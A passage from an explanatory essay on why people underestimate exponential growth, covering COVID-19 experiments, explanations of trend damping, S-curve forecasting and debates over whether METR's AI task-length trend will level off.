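Many students read the logarithmic scale as if it were linear. They took a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to mean 500, when it stands for about 300. The logarithmic scale also made the future easier to predict, because students could see that the Czech line ran in the same direction as Spain's. In the last task, students estimated the number of new Czech cases on day 10. Those with the linear scale answered too low, and those with the logarithmic scale answered too high.

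So neither scale is better for everything, and the choice of scale affects the direction in which readers are likely to err. Training helps somewhat. After two slides of explanation, the computer science students with the ordinary scale raised their average estimate for day 10 from 414 to 615, close to the correct 640. Language students improved from 282 to 406. Before the slides, the two groups had not differed significantly on any question.

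The "correct" prediction in this experiment was an extension of an invented curve. A logarithmic graph makes it easy to see where steady exponential growth leads, so people who use one will predict well if growth stays steady. In late March 2020, a reader who extended a straight line on a logarithmic graph of US cases could have predicted about 769,000 cases by 5 April, more than double the actual number.

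### Whether the bias changed behaviour

Lammers and colleagues argue that people opposed distancing partly because they misjudged exponential growth. Their evidence has the great advantage of being experimental. Participants randomly assigned to estimate growth in steps were more supportive of distancing, and a statistical analysis suggested that their higher estimates accounted for the effect. That analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the estimates. They also measured opinions a few minutes later and never observed whether anyone stayed at home.

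Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated an American online experiment with German students in November 2020. They expected students to be among the least likely to show the bias, especially after months of epidemic news, but it was about as strong as in the American experiment. A simple educational intervention again reduced the bias and raised approval of restrictions on contact. This makes it less likely that the American result was due to chance, but the outcome measured was again approval of restrictions.

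The only evidence on behavior comes from surveys, and their results conflict. Banerjee and colleagues found that more biased people complied less with safety measures overall, objected less when others broke the rules and were more satisfied with their governments. They were less likely to stay at home or avoid gatherings but more likely to wear masks, perhaps because people who go out more need masks more often. *Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior* also found less distancing among more biased people, after controlling for income, education, cognitive skill and attitudes to risk. Demographic characteristics mattered more, however, and the sample was unusual in that almost four in five participants were women and the average household income was about $116,000.

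Fansher and colleagues found hardly any connection between people's case forecasts and their social distancing. In late March, people who forecast more cases reported slightly more distancing. The correlations were 0.09 for the past week and 0.06 for the coming week, where 1 is a perfect match. By 7 April both correlations had disappeared, even among people who took part twice. Stay-at-home orders may have left people with less choice about distancing.

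The clearest negative result comes from *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic* (Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues, 2020), a survey of nearly 7,000 people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States in April and May 2020. It asked how long a flu would take to infect everyone in a city of a million people if the first patient infected two people on the first day and each infected person then infected two more a day. In each country, between 49 and 61 per cent of people chose two months or longer, which is far too long.

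In Chile and Italy, people who chose the official answer, three weeks, were no more willing than others to wear masks, avoid crowds, keep children at home or stay away from hospitals. In China, they were less willing to do all four. In the United States, where the survey asked about policies instead of behaviour, people who answered correctly were more likely to worry about lifting restrictions too soon. Their predicted chance of having this worry was about 90 per cent, nearly twenty percentage points higher than for people who thought the flu would take a year.

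Read literally, the question describes a number of infected people that triples every day, because everyone already infected keeps infecting two more. The whole city would then be infected in 13 days, and the right answer would be two weeks. Three weeks is correct if the number only doubles each day. Podkul and colleagues may therefore have marked some of the people who calculated best as wrong. But people who chose two weeks were not generally more cautious either, so the mistake probably doesn't hide a strong link between calculating well and being cautious.

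China is also a poor place to look for an effect of understanding exponential growth, because total cases there rose by only about 0.1 per cent during the survey, which gave people who understood it little to worry about. Chile is a much fairer test, because its cases rose by 162 per cent during the survey, but understanding made no clear difference there either.

Podkul and colleagues think fear matters more than an understanding of exponential growth to people's willingness to take precautions. In Italy, people who said they felt horrified by COVID-19 were 11 percentage points more willing to wear a mask. In China, they were more willing to take every precaution studied except wearing a mask. But in Chile, horror predicted willingness no better than understanding exponential growth did.

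## Why people flatten rising curves

People underestimated fast growth in most experiments that tested them on it. There are four main explanations. People may neglect compounding, forgetting that the amounts added also grow. They may start from the last value they saw and adjust too little. They may have learned to expect straight lines, or they may sensibly expect growth to slow.

All four explanations predict that people will underestimate exponential growth, so more evidence of underestimation can't be used to choose between them. Their predictions differ more for other curve shapes.

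| Explanation | Exponential growth | A rising straight line | A rise that is levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of compounding | Too low | Accurate | No clear prediction |
| Too small an adjustment from the last value | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| Learned expectation of straight lines | Too low | Accurate | Too high |
| Expectation that growth slows as it usually does | Too low | Too low if the line is steep | Too high if it levels off unusually fast |

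### Differences instead of ratios

Neglect of compounding best explains the answers to questions about interest. When Levy and Tasoff asked what $100 would become after 20 periods at 10 per cent, many people answered exactly $300, which is the total without compounding. Someone who expected growth to slow, or who stayed too close to the starting amount, would rarely give that exact figure. The question also states the growth rate, so people have no reason to guess low out of caution.

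When people see only a series of figures, they have no stated growth rate to misapply, so neglect has to work differently. Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring figures instead of the ratios. If so, people may still compound, but at a rate they have guessed from the wrong evidence. That would explain why the early participants multiplied by a constant factor that was far too small.

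The way psychologists test intuition may make it look worse than it is. In *Experimental Methods Are Not Neutral Tools*, Morais and Hertwig describe their laboratory's review of more than 600 experiments on statistical reasoning. Researchers in the 1960s gave participants practice and feedback, and concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. Later researchers mostly used one-off word problems and concluded that people were poor at it. Morais and Hertwig write about probability, but most tests of compound interest are also one-off word problems. Immediate feedback improves people's estimates of exponential growth too.

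### Learning to expect a straight line

Psychologists use "function learning" experiments to study what people expect of a curve. Participants see pairs of quantities and work out how one depends on the other. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, asked 108 students to learn how the dose of an unknown substance affected arousal. One bar showed the dose, from 0 to 100, and the student adjusted another to predict the arousal, from 0 to 250. In 200 practice rounds, all with doses between 30 and 70, the computer showed the right answer after each guess. Students then predicted the effects of 45 new doses without feedback, including 30 outside the practice range.

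The true relation was a straight line for some students, a hill for others, and for the rest a curve that rises and then levels off. The paper calls this last curve "exponential" because its formula contains an exponential term, but exponential growth gets steeper as it rises, so no student had to extend an accelerating curve.

Inside the practised range, students missed by an average of only about three points. Outside it, students who had learned the hill-shaped curve predicted too gradual a fall. The curve drops to about 2 at both ends of the scale, whereas continuing the slope from the edge of the practised range would give about 77 at both ends. The students' average predictions were 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end, excluding seven students who did not extend the hill on one or both sides. Students also overshot the curve that levels off, as straight-line extrapolation would.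 So a habit of extending straight lines makes forecasts too high when growth is slowing.

To explain these results, DeLosh and colleagues proposed a model in which people remember examples rather than a rule. Given a new dose, a person recalls the nearest dose they practised on, works out the slope from its neighbours and continues in a straight line:

prediction = remembered response + slope × (new dose − remembered dose)

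The model matched the students' predictions better than two models in which people learn a formula and one in which they only recall examples. It was less accurate for the students who learned the straight line, because they answered too low at both ends. The model can reproduce the low answers at the upper end if students have not fully learned the values at the edge of the practised range, but it reproduces those at the lower end less well.

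Straight-line extrapolation would also predict higher answers than people typically gave for the pollution index. Extending the line through the last two figures gives 613 for the fifth year ahead, while the formula that Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted to their participants' answers in 1975 typically gives about 400. Some students, by contrast, did much better than the model. A few of those who learned a hill-shaped curve reproduced it almost perfectly outside the range they had trained on.

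In an experiment at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, researchers put 288 students into 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain learned 50 pairs of bar lengths that followed a rising line, a falling line or a U-shaped curve, or were random. That student then predicted responses to 50 bars without feedback. Each later student learned from the previous student's predictions as if they were correct, then made new predictions for the next.

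In 28 of the chains, the students ended up with a rising straight line. Eight of those chains had started with one. Of the 24 that had not, 20 drifted to it, some from pure noise. Three chains settled on a falling line, and one did not settle on any pattern.

The design relies on Bayes's rule, which weighs each possible explanation by how well it fits the evidence and how plausible it seemed beforehand. Each student in a chain adds a little of their own prior expectations. If learners follow the rule, the original pairs eventually have no effect, and the answers reflect only those expectations. The drift towards rising lines is therefore good evidence that people favour them when the data leave room for doubt.

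The experiment doesn't show where that preference comes from. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, cite evidence that many everyday relations between a cue and an outcome are close to linear, which would give people a reason to learn the preference. The experiment also didn't start any chain with exponential growth, and it showed the bars in random order rather than as a sequence over time. But a doctoral dissertation, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found that people similarly fell back on what they already believed when extrapolating beyond the range they had practised on, even when they had learned the function very well.

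### Seeing a gentler curve in a noisy graph

People can see curves in graphs, not just straight lines. In *Can humans perform mental regression on a graph?* (2021), adults who saw a noisy scatterplot for as little as a tenth of a second could judge whether it was rising and extend it beyond the data, for curves as well as lines.

Ciccione and colleagues could account for their participants' errors by assuming that people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential curve for a quadratic one, whose increases grow by the same amount each time. The table shows three ways to continue a series that ends with 4, 8 and 16.

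| Steps ahead | Straight line | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| 3 | 40 | 64 | 128 |
| 5 | 56 | 116 | 512 |

Someone who sees the quadratic knows that growth is speeding up but still forecasts less than a quarter of the exponential value after five steps. Their answers would fall above the straight line and below the exponential, as most answers did in the COVID-19 studies. After one step, the quadratic forecast is only an eighth too low, a difference that random scatter in the data can easily hide.

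Participants underestimated the growth less when they saw a clean exponential curve instead of scattered points, when the scale was logarithmic, and when they knew more mathematics. This suggests that part of the error comes from difficulty telling two similar curves apart, because removing the noise should not have helped so much if people were just unable to imagine compounding. People may still choose the gentler curve because they expect gentler shapes.

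### A number sense that may be logarithmic

The Mundurucu study also complicates the claim that intuition is linear. In *Log or Linear?*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues found that the 33 Mundurucu adults and children they tested put 3 or 4 at the middle of a line from 1 to 10. The middle is 5.5 on an evenly spaced scale and about 3.2 on a logarithmic one, because 3.2 is about 3.2 times 1 and 10 is about 3.2 times 3.2.

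People with schooling still used a logarithmic scale for some tasks. The most educated Mundurucu spaced Portuguese number words evenly but dots and Mundurucu words logarithmically. American adults spaced number words evenly but gave partly logarithmic answers for sequences of tones and for sets of 10 to 100 dots. Dehaene (2025) still holds that people begin with a compressed scale, which gives large numbers less room, and move to an even one with education.

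Other psychologists doubt that the compression is built in. Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues had 78 Italian students place sets of dots on a line from 1 to 30 (*Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding, Explain Nonlinear Number-to-Space*, 2021). The students' first answers were heavily compressed, but the spacing became more even over just nine attempts. The researchers think that people who are unsure of a number place it closer to the middle of the line, and that they are less sure of large numbers than small ones.

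To test this, Cicchini and colleagues had 90 other students place patches of colour along a line between peach and green. When visual noise blurred the patches near the green end, the answers looked logarithmic. When the noise was at the peach end, they looked exponential. An inborn logarithmic scale presumably would not reverse when the noise moved, so uncertainty alone can produce the pattern. This makes the Mundurucu study weaker evidence for a logarithmic mind, though it does not prove that uncertainty produced the Mundurucu's answers.

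Even if people's number sense were logarithmic, that would not determine how they forecast. Placing a number on a line requires judging its size relative to other numbers, while forecasting requires a belief about what will happen next. Someone can feel that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced and still expect a quantity to rise by 10 a year.

If people perceived numbers logarithmically and extended a trend by equal perceived steps, they would predict exponential growth well, because equal ratios would feel like equal steps. But they would extend straight lines badly. After 20 and 30, they would expect 45, which is one and a half times 30, instead of 40. Ciccione and colleagues' participants extended straight lines accurately and underestimated exponentials, so a logarithmic number sense, if people have one, doesn't explain the bias.

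### Too close to the last value

Forecasting researchers have found the same flattening in ordinary business data and call it trend damping. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) gave 350 business students 18 series with different trends. Their forecasts responded to trend differently from those of a standard statistical method, lying below rising trend lines and above falling ones.

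For a long time the usual explanation was anchoring, the habit of starting from a convenient number and adjusting too little. A forecaster who starts at the last sales figure and moves only part of the way along a rising trend will end up too low. Anchoring would also explain why Timmers and Wagenaar's students overestimated how much of a falling quantity would remain. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* (Tsaneva-Atanasova, Kusev and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which people start from the average of recent values, which would hold their forecasts down even more on a steeply rising series. The five figures of the pollution index, for example, average 47, while the last is 148.

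Harvey and Reimers looked for cases in which people overestimate growth. In their first experiment, online participants played an adviser to a company, saw graphs of 50 past sales figures and predicted the next eight. Some series accelerated, some were straight and some were levelling off. The researchers analysed forecasts from 662 people. Participants generally forecast too little growth for the steeper curves, but they forecast too much for the two that were levelling off.

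Anchoring can't explain forecasts that are too high on a rising series, because people who adjust too little from an anchor always forecast too low. Fansher and colleagues found similar overestimates in April 2020, when people were forecasting an epidemic whose growth was already slowing. One could add that people sometimes adjust too much, but the theory would then need a rule for when they adjust too much and when they adjust too little.

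The second experiment used only straight lines and paid people for accuracy. Participants made shallow lines too steep and steep lines too shallow. They also continued the same line more steeply when the other lines they saw were steep. Damping may therefore be an artefact of the laboratory, since people who see a mixture of trends could drift towards the average.

Harvey and Reimers ruled this out by showing each person just one series. The 965 people whose forecasts they analysed still forecast too flat a path for accelerating and straight series, and too steep a path for series that were levelling off. They had no other graphs to average, so their expectations must have come from outside the experiment.

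### The trends people are used to

Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to the trends they meet in life. Animal populations, tumours and new technologies often grow quickly at first and then slow as they run short of what they need, which produces an S-curve. Someone who has seen this many times has good reason to forecast less growth than a continuation of the trend would produce.

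In effect, such a person combines the trend on the page with a typical one. Suppose someone is used to quantities that rise by 4 units per period and gives the typical and observed trends equal weight. She will forecast a rise of 7 for a line that has been rising by 10, and a rise of 3 for one that has been rising by 2. If the data are noisier, she should trust them less and move her forecast closer to 4. In the first experiment, noise made people flatten steep series more and steepen shallow ones more. Cicchini and colleagues explain judgements on number lines in much the same way, with uncertain judgements drifting towards what is typical.

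Harvey and Reimers didn't measure the trends their participants had met in life, which weakens this explanation. They inferred those trends from the forecasts, and a researcher with enough freedom to choose the "typical" trend could fit many results. Keren's comparison of Canada and Israel helps here, because inflation gave people in the two countries plainly different experience. By Harvey and Reimers's description, Keren's participants extended a table of four years of food prices. If so, they were continuing a series rather than calculating from a stated rate, which would fit the idea that living with steep trends makes people forecast steeper ones.

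People also made higher forecasts when the graphs were labelled as a company's profits than when they were labelled as its losses. They may have been optimistic, or they may have expected managers to act to reduce the losses. Either way, they were thinking about what the numbers stood for, which none of the explanations based only on the shape of a curve would predict.

### Statisticians flatten trends on purpose

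People's caution would still be a mistake if real trends generally continued. Statisticians have tested this with the damped-trend method, which multiplies the trend by a factor φ (phi), usually between 0 and 1, at each step. From a current level *L* and a trend of *b* per step, the forecast for *h* steps ahead is

*L* + *b*(φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*)

The forecast is a straight line if φ is 1 and stays at the current level if φ is 0. With a level of 100, a trend of 10 and a φ of 0.9, the first step adds 9, the second 8.1 and the third about 7.3.

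| Steps ahead | Straight line | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 109 |
| 5 | 150 | 137 |
| 10 | 200 | 159 |
| 20 | 300 | 179 |

The damped forecast never reaches 190. Damping also works for compound growth if one applies it to the trend on a logarithmic scale. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10 per cent per step reaches 259 after ten steps, but the damped forecast with a φ of 0.9 is 175.

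In forecasting competitions, researchers hide the latest part of many real series and compare how well different methods predict it. Harvey and Reimers report that in 1985 Gardner and McKenzie tried damping trends on the 1,001 series from M1, the first large competition. Damping made forecasts more accurate at longer horizons, and a similar comparison on the 3,003 series from the later M3 competition gave the same result. Apart from damping, complicated methods had been almost no more accurate than simple ones. Gardner and McKenzie also concluded that forecasters should damp more when a series is noisy or its trend is erratic, as people already do without instruction.

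These comparisons set damped trends against straight lines, so on average even linear extrapolation predicted too much change at longer horizons. This is evidence against treating linear thinking as a reliable cause of forecasts that are too low. But an average over thousands of series is a poor guide to any one of them, and a forecaster who damped the early growth of a quantity that went on doubling for decades would have been badly wrong. The competitions show that flattening is a good default for someone who knows only a series' past values.

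### Matching the explanations to the four judgements

Neglect of compounding is clearly the most likely explanation for errors in calculation. Many wrong answers are exactly what simple interest would produce, and experience of slowing trends does not explain them.

People can tell curves from lines, but they sometimes mistake an exponential for a gentler curve. The best explanation is that the data are noisy and people expect simple shapes. Clean data help, and the telephone experiment suggests that people lean toward simple shapes when the data are unclear.

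The errors people make when continuing a series probably have more than one cause. A pull towards familiar trends best explains why people flatten steep series and steepen ones that are levelling off, a pattern anchoring can't explain. This pull is a less convincing explanation for the pollution index. An answer of about 400, where the exponential gives 22,026, is far too low to be ordinary caution, and it seems more likely that people judged growth by the differences between successive figures. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking participants what growth rate they see in the figures and whether they expect it to last.

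People who expect growth to slow are making a judgement about whether it will persist. That judgement may be wrong for a particular technology, but correcting it takes evidence about the limits to that technology's growth rather than better arithmetic.

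## Whether a growth trend will continue or level off

Experiments on compounding cannot show whether a particular quantity will keep growing, because that depends on what drives the growth and what could stop it. People who doubt exponential forecasts often reply that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-curves. This is true of anything physical, but it is only useful in a forecast if one knows roughly when the curve will bend, which is almost impossible to estimate from the early part of an S-curve.

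### Why early data hide the ceiling

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. It describes a quantity *X* whose growth depends both on how much of it there is already and on how much room remains below a ceiling *M*:

d*X*/d*t* = α*X*(1 − *X*/*M*)

Here α is the growth rate at the very start. A few rabbits in a large fenced field multiply at nearly that rate, and the growth slows as they run short of grass. The equation has the solution

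*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−α(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t*₀ is the inflection point, the moment when *X* reaches half its ceiling. Before it, each period adds more than the last, and after it each period adds less.

Far below the ceiling, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1, which leaves ordinary exponential growth. If that early exponential simply continued, it would reach *M*e^(α(*t* − *t*₀)). Dividing the S-curve by this gives 1 − *X*/*M*, so the S-curve falls short of the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. (For an exponential that starts at the first observation, this is a very good approximation as long as growth began far below the ceiling.)

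| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Growth left before the ceiling | Initial doubling times until halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10.0 |
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 10-fold | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 4-fold | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 2-fold | 0 |

When a quantity reaches 5 per cent of its ceiling, a doubling time that began at seven months has lengthened only to about 7.4 months, yet the halfway point is little more than four doublings away. Few measurements are precise enough to detect such a small change. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of test tasks to make its estimates of AI task length more precise, but the upper bound for one leading model was still 2.3 times the estimate.

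Suppose a quantity has reached 100 and has stayed within 10 per cent of an exponential. If its growth is logistic, its ceiling could be 2,000 or 200,000, because it would so far have fallen only 5 per cent or 0.05 per cent below the exponential. After ten times the initial doubling time, it would be at about 1,960 with the lower ceiling and about 68,000 with the higher one. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available.

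### The case that growth must end

The sceptics still have a strong argument. Every exponential forecast assumes that growth will last until the predicted date, and forecasters seldom explain why it should. Whether the forecast comes true depends on when growth ends, so a forecast that doesn't address this is incomplete.

The physicist Theodore Modis has made this case against Kurzweil for years. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argued that every exponential in a real growth process is part of some logistic curve. Modis says Kurzweil agrees, but expects growth to level off only after the singularity. They therefore disagree about where the ceiling lies, and Modis tried to locate it in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012).

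He reasoned that once a quantity passes about 13 per cent of its ceiling, nobody can mistake its S-curve for an exponential. A process that still looks exponential must therefore have at least sevenfold growth left. He also thought that a process below roughly a tenth of its ceiling cannot yet affect society seriously. From this and a few historical cases, he concluded that a trend that looks explosive and already affects society seriously has at most about fourteenfold growth left, too little to produce a singularity.

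The second step is doubtful. By 30 March 2020, the United States had counted 166,000 COVID-19 cases, about 0.05 per cent of its population, and much of the country had already shut down. Even if actual infections were ten times the counted cases, the epidemic was seriously affecting society when it had reached well under 1 per cent of its possible size.

Modis's own forecasts have a mixed record. He fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988 and predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3 per cent of American deaths. Many people expected far worse, but later figures matched his forecast well. But he expected internet use to level off at 72 per cent of people in the United States and to rise little above 67 per cent in the European Union. About nine in ten people in each are now online.

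His two fits to world population differ much more. An S-curve fitted to the years from 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion people, while one fitted to the past two thousand years heads for 1.75 trillion. Modis gives the larger figure an uncertainty of 75 per cent either way, but even the bottom of that range is more than 400 billion. Such a margin of error assumes that the curve has the right shape and covers the right period. (He suggests that the smaller curve could be one step in the larger one.)

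Some technologies level off. A British jet set an air speed record of 975 km/h in 1945, and an American SR-71 reached about 3,530 km/h in 1976, so the record doubled roughly every 17 years. Had that rate continued, aeroplanes would now fly fast enough to orbit the Earth, but the 1976 record still stands. Astral Codex Ten attributes this partly to the physical limits of the last type of engine and partly to a lack of economic and political will to develop another.

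### "The Sigmoids Won't Save You"

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to the slogan in May 2026. He agrees that all exponentials end, but objects to people using this to dismiss a forecast without saying when the end will come. He adds that growth need not level off just when someone happens to be looking at the graph.

Alexander gives three examples of forecasters who predicted the end of a trend too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that birth rates would soon level off in countries where they had been falling steadily, but they kept falling. The decline has to end at some point, and Alexander thinks it may have ended in South Korea in 2025, while birth rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling. His second example is a series of forecasts that solar power would stop accelerating, and the third is a paper about AI from the Wharton School of the University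 of Pennsylvania.

Alexander chose these cases because they failed, so they cannot show how often such forecasts fail. Modis's AIDS forecast succeeded, and damping trends improved accuracy on average in the forecasting competitions. Alexander's examples do show that when a trend is certain to turn, it can still be very hard to predict when, even for an organisation with good data and long experience.

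### The Wharton forecast

METR calls the task length that Cotra tried to predict the "time horizon". In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they put any inflection point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) is a version of the position paper described earlier. It fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date.

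This implies a very low ceiling, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR put GPT-5, released two months after that point, at 2 hours 17 minutes. A curve that passes close to GPT-5 therefore has a ceiling of about four and a half hours at most.

On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, the figure Cotra cited in March, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end of that interval is above the implied ceiling. Ge and colleagues had also left out Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added in December. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with the METR researcher David Rein, gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes, already slightly above the ceiling.

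The exponential forecast was also too low, because growth had sped up. Starting from GPT-5's horizon and doubling every seven months gives a little over four hours by late February. The S-curve's failure therefore does not show that extending the old trend would have been accurate.

The logistic curve's close fit to past data made it look better than it was. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues calculated both errors from the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted its line to their logarithms. Squared errors calculated this way depend almost entirely on the newest models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, and a 10 per cent error on a horizon of 160 minutes counts 1,600 times as much as a 10 per cent error on GPT-4's. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter to adjust.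 Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

They also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for what the models gained when companies began training them to reason step by step in 2024. In this fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own inflection point in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

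That forecast has also failed so far. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update found task length still doubling about every 3.6 months. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans probably don't explain this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treated those estimates in different ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

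Ge and colleagues had presented their curves as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they also called plausible. They deserve some credit for making a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike people who only repeat the slogan.

Whether a trend appears to level off also depends on the measure. A test score out of 100 has to flatten as it nears 100, even if the models taking the test are improving faster. A time horizon has no ceiling, but it isn't a direct measure of ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale exists on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Two people can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AI is levelling off, if they plot different measures.

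### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what causes the trend. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from assuming that we come across the trend at a random point in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend has lasted *t* years, it will last at least *s* more only if that fraction is no more than *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the chance that it ends within *s* years is

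*s* / (*t* + *s*)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes *t* seven years.

| Years from 2026 | Chance that the trend has ended |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 20 | 74% |
| 63 | 90% |

He says the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long survival. The outcome also varies widely with how long the trend lasts. If task length doubled every seven months, two more years would multiply it by about 11 and seven more years by 4,096.

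The formula assumes that trends of this kind have no typical lifespan, and it can be wrong when they do. Marcus's baby doubled its weight in four months, so the formula gives it a one-in-four chance of keeping up that rate for another year, by which time it would weigh 128 pounds. Nobody would use the formula for babies, because we know how they grow, but an unfamiliar process may also have a typical lifespan.

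People also don't usually notice trends at random moments. A trend attracts more attention as it grows, so most people who ask how long it will last may be asking late in its life. If so, the rule would overestimate how much of the trend remains.

The starting date can change the answer even more. Ge and colleagues treat the training of models to reason as a separate technology that began in September 2024. By that count, the trend was only 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and the rule gives it a 55 per cent chance of ending within two years instead of 22 per cent. People who disagree about whether AI progress is one trend or several will therefore get different answers from the same rule.

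It is also unclear what counts as the end of a trend. Alexander applies the rule to the time before a trend "changes shape", which includes speeding up. By that standard, the trend of doubling every seven months has already ended, because the doubling time is now much shorter.

Alexander says that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level should either describe what will stop it or explain why Lindy's Law doesn't apply. That is a fair demand of someone who is sure AI will stop short. But under Lindy's Law the trend has an even chance of ending by 2033, so the law doesn't justify certainty that the trend will continue.

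### When one S-curve follows another

When a technology reaches its limit, another with a higher limit may replace it, and Kurzweil argues that new paradigms keep replacing exhausted ones in this way. A series of such S-curves can produce exponential growth but does not guarantee it. Suppose each technology multiplies performance by ten and then stalls. If a new one arrives every five years, performance rises ten-million-fold in 35 years, in even steps on a logarithmic scale. If the first technology takes five years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, performance rises only a thousandfold in the same 35 years.

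Ge and colleagues prove that the product of a fixed number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then ever more slowly as one component after another levels off, and finally stops growing. The product has to level off because their model allows no new components. They point out that the main question is whether researchers will make another advance as large as reasoning, which no one can determine by fitting curves.

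Modis argues that the stack of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. He thinks successive products replace each other faster as the larger curve approaches its ceiling. He estimates that a technology is about 87 per cent exhausted when its products last only a third as long as they once did.

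The elements are a persuasive case because only a limited number occur in nature, but other stacks have started growing again after they seemed finished. Modis used American oil as an example of a completed bend. Total production since 1859 looked exponential until 1951 and then closely followed an S-curve. Yearly output fell for decades after 1970, but then fracking extracted oil from rock that earlier wells could not exploit, and in 2018 output passed the old record. The earlier production figures contained no sign of fracking, so even a curve that fit them very well could not have predicted the recovery.

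### What justifies expecting growth to last

Someone who knows what drives growth and what limits it can often do better than any of these rules. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million have an infection that doubles every three days. If nobody's behaviour changes and everyone is susceptible, half the city will be infected after about 30 days, according to the logistic formula. If only 100,000 people are susceptible, half of them will be infected after about 20 days. A tenfold error in the limit moves the turning point by only about ten days, so even a rough estimate of the limit is very useful for predicting when the turning point will come.

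The forecaster also has to know whether the inputs to growth will continue. In the epidemic, the main input was contact between people. Contact fell in the spring of 2020, so a three-day doubling time was out of date within weeks. For the air speed record, Alexander suggests that an engineer could have worked out how fast the last type of engine could go. But predicting that the record would stand for decades also took an economist, who could see that no country had enough reason to pay for the next type.

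*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, names five possible limits on AI progress: computing power, algorithms, training data, the slowness of real-world experiments and the unpredictability of the world. It predicts that they will take effect at about the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". The limits are real, but the essay gives little reason for placing them there. Its estimate for data, for instance, starts from the guess that companies had already used a tenth of all books and internet text, and assumes that models can gain little from other sources. One reader accepted that AI would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability.

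Some of the inputs to AI are easier to forecast, because companies plan data centres years ahead and analysts can estimate their cost and computing power. Alexander reports that forecasters who study these inputs expect the current pace of scaling to be possible for another few years, which is a good reason to expect growth to continue for about that long. After that, a forecast depends much more on new research ideas, which have so far kept progress going when training data looked likely to run short. Nobody knows when those ideas will come or how capable AI can become, so a confident prediction of when growth will level off needs as much justification as a confident prediction that it will continue.

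## How forecasters have done on AI and solar power

In 2009, the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that capacity would reach 244 GW by 2030, but capacity passed that level in 2016. In later outlooks, the agency started from the higher totals but again projected that yearly installations would stay roughly level. By the energy analyst Nat Bullard's count, installations over most of the 2010s were typically 235 per cent higher than the agency's five-year forecasts, or more than three times as large.

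The agency underestimated growth, as the claim that human intuition is linear predicts. Getting from 23 GW to 244 GW in 21 years takes about 10.5 GW of new panels a year, only a little more than the roughly 8 GW installed in 2009. The table projects the 2009 figures forward both in a straight line and at 50 per cent growth a year, roughly the rate at the time.

| End of year | Adding 8 GW a year | Growing 50% a year | Actual |
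|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 79 GW | 393 GW | about 300 GW |
| 2024 | 143 GW | about 10,000 GW | about 2,000 GW |

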